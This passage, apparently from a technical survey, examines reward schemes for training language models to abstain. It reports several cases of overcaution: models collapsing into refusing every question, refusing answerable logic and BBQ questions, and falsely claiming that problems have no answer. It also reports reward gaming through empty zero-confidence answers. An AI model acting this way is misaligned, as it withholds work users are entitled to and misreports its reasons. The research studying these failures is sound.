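Rewards based on labels can also teach a model to check retrieved documents. In *Reward Shaping for Robust Refusal in Small Language Models*, Rajapakse and de Rijke (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on questions that require facts from several documents. They made an unanswerable version of each question by replacing all the relevant documents with others from a keyword search. For these versions, the model had to output a fixed refusal code.

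The correct response, whether an answer or the code, earned a bonus, and anything else incurred an equal penalty. The bonus started at 3 points to allow exploration and grew to 7 during training. A relevance term rewarded reasoning that a ranking model scored as more relevant to the question than any single document. Another term came from Skywork-v0.2-8B, the reward model that scored the unsupported answer higher in 92% of ContextualJudgeBench's unanswerable pairs. Refusals still rose, so the other terms must have outweighed any bias toward unsupported answers.

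The table averages results over four datasets.

| Measure | Before training | Trained without relevance term | Trained with relevance term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused, evidence missing | 62.7% | 94.6% | 90.3% |
| Refused, evidence present | 9.9% | 35.9% | 28.2% |
| Discrimination gap (points) | 52.8 | 58.7 | 62.1 |
| Correct answers, evidence present | 43.3% | 48.5% | 54.4% |

Training without the relevance term raised correct refusals by 32 points and false refusals by 26, so most of the change came from the model refusing more often in general. Adding the relevance term reduced correct refusals somewhat, but it reduced false refusals by more.

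The effect of the full reward differed greatly between datasets. On BeerQA, the source of the training questions, the gap grew from 61 to 87 points. On StrategyQA, it shrank from 53 to 45 because the model abstained on 55% of the questions whose evidence was present. Those questions often depend on a reasoning step that no document states. The model had apparently learned to look for explicit support, as in its training questions, and missed evidence that only implied the answer.

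### Penalising wrong answers in training

A success-keyed reward doesn't require questions to be labelled as answerable or unanswerable. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the one from the puzzle example, called a ternary reward because it has three values, and compared it with a binary reward that gives −1 for both wrong answers and abstentions. If none of the sampled responses is correct, the binary reward scores them all the same, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. The ternary reward still scores any abstentions above the wrong answers.

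With $n_c$ correct and $n_w$ wrong answers among $G$ responses, the average ternary reward is $(n_c - n_w)/G$. An abstention earns 0, so its advantage is positive whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones. Once the model improves enough on a question that correct answers outnumber wrong ones, the advantage becomes negative and training discourages abstaining.

Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions with retrieved documents, and tested on CRAG and three other datasets. The table shows the averages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with documents supplied.

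| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 8.2% | 54.1% |
| Binary reward | 52.2% | 0.1% | 47.7% |
| Ternary reward | 44.4% | 36.8% | 18.8% |

The ternary reward cut wrong answers by almost two-thirds and raised accuracy, but the binary reward raised accuracy by 8 points more. In avoiding errors, the ternary-trained model therefore also abstains on some questions it could have answered correctly. On a subset of CRAG so hard that almost no method answered correctly, the ternary-trained model abstained on 84.5% of questions and got the other 15.5% wrong, while the binary-trained model got nearly all of them wrong.

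The models couldn't answer these questions, and the reward doesn't distinguish them from questions that nobody could answer from the documents. A correct answer from memory earns a reward of 1 even if the documents don't support it.

As expected, raising the reward for abstaining led to more abstentions and fewer wrong answers. On CRAG, a reward of −0.5 produced 15.4% abstentions and 26.9% wrong answers, a reward of 0 produced 24.0% and 19.4%, and a reward of 0.5 produced 33.7% and 15.8%. Accuracy fell from 57.7% to 56.6% and then to 50.5%. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is best, but they judge this by correct answers minus wrong ones, which also gives abstentions 0 points. If the test gave half a point for each abstention, the model trained with 0.5 would score higher than the one trained with 0, with 51.6 points per hundred questions against 49.2.

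They also tried rewarding abstention on questions the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. This didn't improve the ternary reward. They suggest that the list of failed questions went out of date as the model learned.

### Telling a model the penalty and training with it

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, first asked whether training was necessary. They told 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, to maximise their expected score, with a wrong answer losing 1, 5, 25 or 100 points and "I don't know" losing none. Under Chow's threshold, a model facing a 100-point penalty should answer only if it is more than 99% confident.

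On 1,273 medical exam questions, no model abstained at any penalty, although they got 6 to 36% wrong. On school arithmetic they almost never abstained. Some models abstained more as the penalty rose, but only on graduate-level science questions, where GPT-4o's abstention rate went from 4.9% with no stated penalty to 20.8% at a penalty of 100. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the frontier models in the *Nature* case study abstained more as the stated threshold rose, so current models may respond better.

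Mohamadi and colleagues then trained models with the penalty, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. A wrong answer receives a reward of $-\lambda$, as under a penalised scoring rule, so setting $\lambda = 1$ gives TruthRL's ternary reward. They trained a separate model for each $\lambda$.

One set of experiments used logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. With $\lambda = 0$, a 1.7-billion-parameter model answered about 15% of the puzzles wrongly and almost never abstained. With $\lambda = 1$, it abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones, and answered at most 3% of all puzzles wrongly. With $\lambda = 20$, it abstained on every puzzle. Every puzzle has a known solution, so all of these abstentions are false, though abstaining may be sensible for a model that can't find the solution.

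The results for a 4-billion-parameter model on difficult mathematics problems are less extreme.

| Training penalty $\lambda$ | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% |

Training with a penalty of 1 removes nearly half the wrong answers and lowers accuracy by less than 1 point. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 lowers accuracy by about 19 points and removes only 2.5 points of errors. The model trained with $\lambda = 1$ scores highest even when the test penalty is 2 or 5, narrowly ahead of the models trained for those penalties. A developer who faces moderate penalties may therefore gain little by matching the training penalty to them exactly.

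Jha and colleagues rewarded models with 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, varied the reward for abstaining, and found that its effect depends heavily on the model. On medical multiple-choice questions, a reward of 0 for abstaining led their 2-billion-parameter model to abstain 78% of the time and answer 15% correctly. A 4-billion-parameter model from another family abstained 16% of the time and answered 55.7% correctly. The smaller model had been right on less than half the questions before training, so it would have lost points by answering them all.

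A single model that takes the penalty $\lambda$ from its prompt would be more convenient than a separate model for each penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues trained such a model, but its abstention rate on the mathematics problems varied by only 8 points across penalties, compared with 34 for the separate models.

Mohamadi and colleagues also use abstentions to decide which model should answer. The model trained with $\lambda = 10$ tries first, and if it abstains, the question passes to models trained with lower penalties until one answers. On the mathematics problems, this procedure got 90.0% right with an average of 1.58 attempts. It suits questions that are merely hard, but an underdetermined question would also be passed on until it reached the model trained never to abstain. They assume that every question has a verifiable answer, and they contrast their method with Abstain-R1, which rewards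 abstaining when the given information can't settle the question.

### Adjusting the reward to each question

The ternary reward gives every abstention 0, whether the model nearly always fails the question or nearly always solves it. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, adjust it using the attempts that GRPO already samples. They estimate the success rate $p$ as the share of correct responses among those that gave an answer. Abstaining avoids an expected loss of $1-p$ and gives up an expected gain of $p$, so they value it at

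$$(1-p) - p = 1 - 2p$$

Answering is worth $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ on average. The table works this out for three success rates.

| $p$ | Value of answering | TIAR's value for abstaining | Lead of abstaining: ternary reward | Lead of abstaining: TIAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −1.2 |

The ternary reward already favors abstaining over answering by $1-2p$, and TIAR adds the same amount again. This doubles the incentive but leaves the threshold between abstaining and answering at $p = 0.5$.

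Putting $1-2p$ directly into the reward also changes the advantages of the attempted answers, because GRPO measures every response against the group's average. In the bicycle puzzle, one of the six attempted answers is correct, so $p = 1/6$ and each abstention would earn 0.67. That raises the average and lowers the correct answer's advantage from 2.12 to 1.54, so training reinforces a rare success less. When Pan and colleagues tried this, accuracy fell by 0.76 points. TIAR therefore calculates the advantages with the ternary reward, then adds $1-2p$ only to the abstentions' advantages. In the puzzle, the correct answer's advantage stays at 2.12 and each abstention's rises from 0.71 to 1.37.

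Pan and colleagues trained on 656 CRAG questions, all of which had answers, and tested on AbstentionBench. The benchmark's underspecified mathematics problems are the closest it comes to questions with missing evidence.

| Model and reward | Abstained, unanswerable problems | Accuracy, answerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ternary | 65.5% | 90.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, TIAR | 63.8% | 91.7% |
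| Qwen3-8B, ternary | 97.5% | 98.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, TIAR | 97.6% | 98.5% |

The differences are small, and each result comes from a single training run. Across AbstentionBench, TIAR had the better F1 on 17 of 31 datasets for the Llama model. The comparison doesn't include an untrained model, so it doesn't show how much either reward improved abstention when evidence is missing. As a rough comparison, the same Llama model refused 79% of problems from this dataset after label-keyed training with SUM, under a stricter rule that counted only the exact words "I don't know". Pan and colleagues propose future work on linking abstention to whether the context is sufficient.

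### Search agents and batch-wide refusals

An agent that searches for evidence has a further reason to abstain too often, because refusing is less work than searching again. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained such agents with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward for abstaining starts from

$$1 - p^{\gamma}$$

where $p$ is the success rate on that question of an earlier version of the agent that couldn't abstain, with a minimum of 0.05. The number $\gamma$, which they call the courage factor, lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 1$, abstaining pays below a success rate of 0.5. With $\gamma = 0.2$, it pays only below about 0.25, so the agent has to try harder questions.

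They then compare the share of abstentions in each training batch with the share they expect, which is the average of $1 - p^\gamma$ over the batch's questions. Too many abstentions lower the reward for every abstention in the batch, and too few raise it. If they expect 20% and the agent abstains on 60%, an abstention that would have earned 0.4 earns −0.3, less than a wrong answer. This keeps the overall rate near its target, but a justified abstention can lose points because the agent abstained on too many other questions.

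The table gives averages over three sets of questions that require several searches. A stronger model's searches had already taught these agents the basics.

| Training | Correct | Refused | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for abstaining | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| Fixed reward of 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| Adjusted reward, $\gamma = 0.2$ | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |
| 30% unanswerable questions, no abstention bonus on the rest | 55.7% | 1.8% | 56.7% |

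The adjusted reward made the agent's answers more reliable than the fixed one did, and it gave up fewer correct answers.

Zhang and colleagues count the last row as a failure because the agent stayed overconfident despite training on unanswerable questions. But their test never counts a refusal as correct, and a label-keyed reward encourages the agent to answer almost every answerable question. Only a test that included unanswerable questions could show whether the agent had learned to recognise them or had never learned to refuse.

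## Why abstention rewards can end in refusing everything

A reward that favors abstaining on doubtful questions can produce a model that abstains on every question. Mohamadi and colleagues saw this on logic puzzles when they set the penalty for a wrong answer at 20. A better policy was available, since their model trained with a penalty of 10 averaged 0.559 points per puzzle when they scored it with a penalty of 20, and a model that always abstains scores 0. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how training can miss a better policy while the average reward keeps rising.

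### Two forces that fade together

Che and colleagues describe the choice between answering and abstaining with a single number, $v$. The model answers with probability $\sigma(v)$, where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function that converts score differences into preferences. It answers 88% of the time at $v = 2$ and 1.8% of the time at $v = -4$.

With a penalty of $\lambda$ for wrong answers, an answer with probability $q$ of being right is worth $m = (1+\lambda)q - \lambda$ on average and an abstention is worth 0, so the expected reward is $\sigma(v)\,m$. Training changes $v$ in proportion to the slope of this reward:

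$$\frac{d}{dv}\big[\sigma(v)\,m\big] = \sigma'(v)\,m, \qquad \sigma'(v) = \sigma(v)\big(1-\sigma(v)\big)$$

The factor $\sigma'(v)$ is largest when the model answers half the time, and it shrinks towards zero as the model gets closer to always or never answering. When a model hardly ever answers, the reward therefore has almost no effect on how often it answers.

Developers often rely on the drift penalty to keep a policy near the original model. If the original model answered with probability $\sigma_0 = \sigma(v_0)$, the distance for this two-way choice is

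$$D = \sigma\ln\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_0} + (1-\sigma)\ln\frac{1-\sigma}{1-\sigma_0}$$

Its derivative with respect to $\sigma$ is $v - v_0$, so by the chain rule its derivative with respect to $v$ is $\sigma'(v)(v - v_0)$. The pull back towards the original model is then $\beta\,\sigma'(v)(v_0 - v)$, which contains the same factor $\sigma'(v)$ as the push from the reward. As $v$ falls, the distance $v_0 - v$ grows linearly, but $\sigma'(v)$ shrinks exponentially.

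Suppose four-fifths of a model's training questions are hard and the rest are easy, and it answers 25% of the hard ones and 95% of the easy ones correctly. With $\lambda = 4.5$, the expected reward for answering is −3.125 on a hard question and +0.725 on an easy one, or −2.355 on average. For simplicity, the same $v$ applies to every question, with $v_0 = 2$ and $\beta = 0.01$.

| $v$ | Questions answered | Push from the reward | Pull back | Average reward |
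|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | −0.247 | 0 | −2.07 |
| −4 | 1.8% | −0.042 | +0.0011 | −0.042 |
| −8 | 0.03% | −0.0008 | +0.00003 | −0.0008 |

The average reward rises from −2.07 to almost 0, so a developer who watches only that average sees steady improvement. The best policy would answer only the easy questions and earn +0.145 on average.

A short calculation explains the shape of the curve. When $v$ is very negative, $\sigma(v)$ and $\sigma'(v)$ are both close to $e^v$. If we ignore the weak pull back, $v$ then changes at the rate $-2.355\,e^v$, so $e^{-v}$ grows at the constant rate 2.355. After training time $t$, the share of questions answered is about $1/(2.355\,t)$ and the average reward is about $-1/t$. Che and colleagues prove that the same law holds, up to logarithmic factors, in a model that can partly tell questions apart.

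The drift penalty cannot rule out total abstention either, because it stays finite even when the model abstains on every question. For a model that originally answered 88% of questions, the penalty would be $\beta\ln(1/0.12)$, or $2.12\beta$. At $\beta = 0.05$, the top of the range that Che and colleagues consider typical, that is 0.11 points, while total abstention gains 2.07 points in this example. A bonus for varied output has the same vanishing factor. Measuring the distance from the original model to the policy, rather than the reverse, would leave a pull that does not vanish, but that is not the standard penalty.

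### Three conditions for collapse

In this analysis, a model collapses into refusing everything only if three conditions hold. First, its average chance of being right must be below the abstention threshold, so that answering every question loses points on average. Second, it must sometimes abstain during training, so that abstaining competes with answering. Third, the questions must share a limited internal signal, so that training the model to abstain on hard questions also makes it answer fewer easy ones.

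The last condition matters because a model with a separate $v$ for every question would not collapse. Each $v$ would settle where push and pull balance, at $v_0 + m/\beta$. In the example, this value is far above zero for the easy questions and far below zero for the hard ones, which is almost exactly what the scoring rule is meant to produce.

Che and colleagues study a case between these extremes. Their $v$ is the sum of a bias common to all questions and a bounded term that varies with the model's confidence. In principle, training could lower the bias while the other term keeps the model answering easy questions, but that term grows only with the logarithm of training time. The model eventually starts answering again, but often only after far more training than is realistic.

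### How group normalisation changes the penalty

Che and colleagues show that GRPO can erase the chosen penalty when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With $\lambda = 4.5$, the model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds $4.5/5.5$, or 0.82, but in a group of eight responses with one answer and seven abstentions, the division removes the effect of the penalty's size.

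| The one answer is | Average reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of the answer | Advantage of each abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Wrong | −0.563 | 1.488 | −2.65 | +0.38 |

The wrong answer costs 4.5 times as much as the correct one earns, but the two advantages have the same size. A larger penalty increases the standard deviation in proportion, so the division cancels it. The expected advantage of answering is

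$$2.65q - 2.65(1-q) = 2.65(2q-1)$$

which is positive whenever $q$ exceeds 0.5. An answer with a 70% chance of being right loses 0.65 points on average under the rule, yet training makes it more likely.

This happens when answers are so rare that a group seldom contains more than one. When answers are common, the division changes the speed of training but not the threshold. For questions with $q$ between 0.5 and 0.82, training therefore lowers a high answer rate and raises a very low one. The rate settles at roughly one over the group size, so this training setting determines how often the model gives answers it should withhold.

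Subtracting the average without dividing restores the intended threshold, since $0.875q - 3.94(1-q)$ is positive only above 0.82. It doesn't prevent collapse, because the hard questions still push the common bias down. Discarding groups with identical rewards and sampling new ones doesn't prevent it either. Che and colleagues prove that this leaves the reward's expected push per sampled response unchanged.

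### Silencing questions the model can answer

Che and colleagues then trained real models, Qwen2.5-1.5B in three runs and Qwen2.5-7B in one. To meet the first condition, they built a training set in which 80% of the questions were ones the model got right 15 to 35% of the time and 20% were ones it got right at least 90% of the time. The model's first token had to be a symbol for either answering or refusing, so they could read the probability of answering directly. They did not divide rewards by the standard deviation, which rules out group normalisation as the cause.

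Che and colleagues tracked 500 easy questions held out of training. In all three runs of the smaller model, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten optimiser steps. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. When they forced the model to answer each question 256 times, it was still right 94 to 97% of the time, so it had stopped answering questions it could still solve.

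A control run shows that the pressure to refuse came from the reward on the hard questions. Che and colleagues removed that reward and kept everything else the same, including the drift penalty and the random choices. The median on the easy questions stayed at 1.000 throughout. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient was 0 and the drift penalty gradient was below $2\times10^{-10}$ in size. In the control, the reward gradient was 108.

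The 7-billion-parameter model was more cautious at the start. When it had the option to abstain, it answered only 51% of the questions it could answer. It also collapsed by step 10, and its median stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. Between steps 6,310 and 7,943 it began answering again, and its median returned to 1.0, but the average over the questions reached only 0.65. The theory predicts a late escape like this, but a single run provides little evidence about when to expect one.

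### KARL's abstention trap

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) independently reports early collapse when training with the ternary reward on NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions. At a batch size of 64, the model soon abstained on every question and stopped learning. At 128 and 256, it lost accuracy early in training but still answered some questions.

They trace this "abstention trap" to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, which are the most common kind of mixed group early in training. Every abstention in such a group has a positive advantage. Rewarding abstention is reasonable on that question, since the model was wrong every time it tried to answer. It becomes a failure only if the model also starts abstaining on questions it can answer. The signal shared across questions in Che and colleagues' analysis would explain that spread. The first condition also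 held, because the Llama model answered only 38.7% of the questions correctly before training, below the 50% threshold.

KARL's reward depends on whether any response in the group is correct. If at least one is, correct answers earn 1, and wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1. In the first of two training stages, half the data instead uses a plain reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for everything else, so groups in that half with no correct answer have no effect. The second stage uses KARL's reward for all the data.

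The table gives results on NaturalQuestions.

| Model and training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ternary | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ternary | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, KARL | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% |

KARL preserves more correct answers than the ternary reward with both models. Whether it is better overall depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. If each wrong answer cancels a correct one, KARL scores higher than the ternary reward with Llama (26.0 points per hundred questions against 23.4) but lower with Qwen (2.1 against 6.8). Much of Qwen's abstention after ternary training was therefore appropriate, because the model could answer few of the questions correctly.

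The first stage must leave the model still abstaining sometimes. When Gao and colleagues used the plain reward for the whole first stage, the model stopped abstaining, so the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce. When they skipped the first stage, Llama's accuracy fell to 36.0%.

KARL's reward can also penalize correct abstention when evidence is missing. Suppose someone removes the deciding sentence from a passage, so the passage no longer settles a yes-or-no question, but the answer key still lists the old answer. If the model guesses at random eight times, at least one guess matches the key 99.6% of the time. The reward would then count the question as solvable and penalize abstaining as heavily as a wrong answer.

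### Reporting confidence and abstaining later

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence $c$ that its answer is right, and the system withholds the answer at deployment if $c$ is below the threshold. With $y = 1$ for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the training reward is

$$\alpha y + 1 - (c-y)^2$$

The last part is the Brier score turned into a reward. If an answer has probability $q$ of being right and the model reports confidence $c$, the slope of the expected reward in $c$ is $2(q-c)$. When $q = 0.8$ and the model reports 0.1, the slope is 1.4, so the reward still pushes a badly underconfident report upwards. If the model writes its confidence as text, the token probabilities bring a vanishing factor back into the gradient. Che and colleagues argue that this does little harm in practice, because language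 models start out overconfident.

The weight $\alpha$ prevents a different collapse. A model that always reports its true chance $p$ of being right earns an average of $\alpha p - p(1-p)$, leaving out the constant 1.

| $p$ | $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.09 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | 0.39 |

With $\alpha = 0$, a model that is right 30% of the time can raise its reward by giving answers that are certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence. With $\alpha = 1$, more accurate answers always earn more, but the gain is tiny when $p$ is near zero. Che and colleagues therefore require $\alpha > 1$ and used 2 in their experiments.

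Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already trained models with the $\alpha = 1$ version and proved that it favours the answer most likely to be correct, given with calibrated confidence. When they rewarded an initially accurate model for calibration alone, it ended up giving empty or trivial answers with confidence 0, which made it perfectly calibrated but reduced its accuracy to zero.

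With the combined reward, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 62.1% of questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several paragraphs. This was close to the 63.0% it reached after training for correctness alone. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 0.37 to 0.03. On six other datasets it fell only from 0.46 to 0.21, so confidence was still quite inaccurate on unfamiliar questions. The weak incentive near zero accuracy evidently did not matter for a model that began at 39.7% accuracy.

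The choice of scoring rule matters too. Like the Brier score, the logarithmic score is strictly proper, but its penalties have no upper limit. Damani and colleagues compared the two on a toy task in which the model had to predict random draws from five options. When trained with the logarithmic score, the model always gave an invalid answer with confidence 0. With the Brier score, it kept predicting and was right 34.4% of the time. On HotpotQA, though, the model trained with the logarithmic score did not collapse and reached 59.5% accuracy.

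In Che and colleagues' own test, a small trained layer reads the confidence from the model's internal state. On questions the 1.5-billion-parameter model mostly knew, the share whose confidence exceeded the threshold rose from 47% to 78–81% during training. In the single 7-billion-parameter run, the share reached 98%. These results fit the theory, but the smaller model still withheld answers to about a fifth of the questions it could probably have answered. The test also did not examine written confidence under the conditions that cause collapse.

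Training with a penalty can still be the better method when it doesn't collapse. Mohamadi and colleagues compared their penalty-trained models with a model trained to state its confidence, following Damani and colleagues. The two approaches performed equally well when the scoring didn't penalize errors. The penalty-trained models scored higher when it did, especially when the penalty was large.

### Where abstention rewards have not collapsed

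Several experiments with ternary rewards ended in selective abstention. Che and colleagues point out that TruthRL and TIAR both set $\lambda = 1$, so group normalisation leaves their threshold at 0.5. They add that training on questions with retrieved documents probably doesn't meet the first condition. TruthRL's results support this. Its model ended up answering 56.6% of CRAG questions correctly, so answering everything would have earned a positive score even if it had been wrong on all the others. TIAR's training lasted only 20 steps, but that alone can't explain why it avoided collapse, since Che and colleagues' models stopped answering within ten.

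Other results are harder to fit to the theory. On difficult mathematics problems, Mohamadi and colleagues' model trained without a penalty was right 88.5% of the time. With a penalty of 10, answering every problem at that accuracy would lose about a quarter of a point per problem on average, but the model trained with that penalty abstained on only 34% of them. Their results on logic puzzles are closer to the predicted pattern. With a penalty of 10, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% around step 80 and fell back to 10% by step 300, while the model continued to abstain on more than 95% of hard ones.

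The shared factor $\sigma'(v)$ also appears when the reward depends on whether a question is labelled answerable, because the model still chooses between answering and abstaining. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, when half the training problems were unanswerable, abstaining every time would have earned more than answering every time. The model still got about 45% of the answerable problems right. Presumably it could tell the altered, unanswerable problems from the intact ones well enough that learning to abstain on the altered ones did not stop it from answering the intact ones.

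These exceptions don't contradict the theorem, because it does not fully cover ordinary transformers. Its extension to whole responses assumes that separate parameters produce answers and refusals, but a transformer uses the same parameters for both. Che and colleagues tested ordinary transformers, but only from one model family, on short questions, and with a forced choice at the first token. Nobody has yet tested whether refusals in free text behave the same way. Developers can watch for a collapse by tracking the answer rate on questions the model is known to solve, because the average reward can rise even as the model collapses into refusing everything.

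### Confidence when no answer is correct

Reporting confidence in an answer requires a definition of "correct", and missing evidence makes that definition ambiguous. This problem arises in Damani and colleagues' training data. Each HotpotQA item originally includes two paragraphs with the necessary facts. They removed both paragraphs from a third of the items and one from another third, but kept the original reference answers. The model's confidence is therefore its chance of matching the reference answer, whether from the text, from memory or by luck.

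If the bicycle passage lacks its deciding sentence, blue bicycles outnumber red ones nine to one, and the key is still "Blue", the ideal report is "Blue" with 90% confidence. That is above a threshold of 0.82, so the system would give an answer that the passage doesn't support. If the grader instead marks every colour wrong, the ideal confidence is 0 and the system abstains. But the model should also report a confidence near 0 on a solvable puzzle that it always gets wrong, so the user can't tell from the confidence alone whether they need more information or a better solver.

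A developer could mark "this cannot be determined" as the correct answer to underdetermined questions and have the model report its confidence in that answer too. This separates the two cases, but it brings back a choice between answering and abstaining during training, which reintroduces the factor $\sigma'(v)$. Alternatively, the developer could still require an answer and train the model to report two probabilities, one that the evidence is sufficient and one that the answer is right if the evidence is sufficient. A Brier score could train the first against the sufficiency label and the second against the answer key on answerable questions. Removing the sentence about Mara's bicycle should then move the first probability from near 1 to near 0, whatever colour the model guesses.

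## Declining questions that the evidence settles

Even models that never collapse into refusing everything decline some questions they have enough evidence to answer. Some of these false abstentions depend on the options in the prompt. Others come from instructions or training meant to prevent biased or harmful answers.

### Abstention inflation

*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,000 logic problems from two datasets, FLD and FOLIO. In each problem, the given facts either prove or refute a claim. The models first had to choose between "True" and "False". When they were also given the option "Unknown", they chose it for 34.5% of the problems, and their accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 points. Ling and colleagues call this "abstention inflation".

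The wording of the abstention option had little effect. Replacing "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean" changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points, and one model wrote that it would choose "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. The type of question had a larger effect. On four-option questions about science, medicine and other subjects, the models chose an added "Unknown" at most 7.4% of the time.

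Ling and colleagues then retested the models on the logic problems on which they had abstained, this time without the third option. The models got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In a separate run, the models had to choose whether they had abstained because of their own inability or because the problem had no answer. They chose the second explanation in 94.6 to 100% of cases, although every problem had an answer.

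The 66% shows that the models could solve some of the problems they had declined, but probably not most of them. Suppose a model either works out the answer or guesses between two options. If it works out a share $k$ of the problems, its accuracy is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{2}$$

An accuracy of 66% gives $k = 0.32$, so on this estimate the models could work out about a third of the problems and guessed the rest.

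Lost guesses also explain much of the fall in accuracy. The table compares the same estimate, applied to all the problems, with the models' accuracy once "Unknown" was available.

| Model and dataset | Correct without "Unknown" | Estimated share worked out | Correct with "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9% | 23.8% | 23.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78.4% | 56.8% | 53.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5% | 53.0% | 54.1% |
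| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2% | 68.4% | 72.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87.0% | 74.0% | 75.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0% | 76.0% | 79.2% |

The last two columns differ by less than 4 points in every row. The estimate is too simple, because it implies that the models would get only 50% right on the problems they had declined. They probably leaned towards the right answer on some of these problems without having proved it. A model with a 66% chance of being right should answer if a wrong answer loses 1 point, but abstain if it loses 3. Removing "Unknown" also gives the model new information, because it shows that the facts settle the claim.

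The models' explanations are harder to defend, because "this has no answer" was false for every problem, and "I couldn't work it out" would have been honest for many of them. The models could choose only between those two explanations, so the exact percentages may not mean much. Still, a judge shouldn't treat a model's stated reason for abstaining as evidence that information is missing.

The abstentions were systematic. The models abstained again in all three reruns on about two-thirds of the problems they had declined. They also chose "Unknown" much more often when it was the right answer, so their discrimination gap was positive. Abstention rates rose with the number of reasoning steps a problem required, but could exceed 20% even on problems with one to three steps.

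Instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of good responses, also contributed. Among small Gemma models, the instruction-tuned versions abstained more than the untuned ones, but the difference mostly disappeared at 26 and 31 billion parameters. Ling and colleagues did not examine the training data, but they suspect that the examples don't distinguish between abstaining because the evidence is missing and abstaining because the problem is too hard. A reward based on success also fails to distinguish between the two.

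### Two versions of every BBQ question

The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) is a 2022 test of social bias with 58,492 multiple-choice questions. Its questions come in two versions, much like the question about Jon's bicycle. In an invented example in the same style, a grandmother and her grandson are trying to pay for parking with an app, and the question is which of them finds the app confusing. The options are the grandmother, the grandson and "can't be determined".

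In the ambiguous version, the passage stops there and "can't be determined" is correct. This tests whether a model fills the gap with a stereotype. The disambiguated version adds that the grandson couldn't find the payment button, so his grandmother did it for him, to test whether the model accepts the facts it is given. Unlike in the Arctic test, all the necessary facts are in the prompt, so abstaining on the disambiguated version is hard to justify.

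*Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (Yang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) reports that prompts against bias made some older models abstain more on both versions. The table shows the results of adding a short phrase to Mistral-7B's prompt and of asking GPT-3.5-Turbo to reason step by step about bias. The last column gives the discrimination gap.

| Model and prompt | Ambiguous, correct | Disambiguated, correct | Disambiguated, abstained | Gap (points) |
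|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ordinary | 35.9% | 77.3% | 13.4% | 22.5 |
| Mistral-7B, against bias | 90.0% | 17.1% | 77.1% | 13.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, ordinary | 78.6% | 89.1% | 7.1% | 71.5 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, against bias | 98.0% | 71.5% | 26.8% | 71.1 |

Mistral-7B became worse at telling the two versions apart. GPT-3.5-Turbo told them apart as well as before but abstained about 20 points more often on both. When Yang and colleagues removed the option to abstain, Mistral-7B with the same added phrase got 66.4% of the disambiguated questions right, so it could use many of the passages it had declined to answer from. Without the phrase it got 87.8%, which suggests the phrase also made its answers less accurate.

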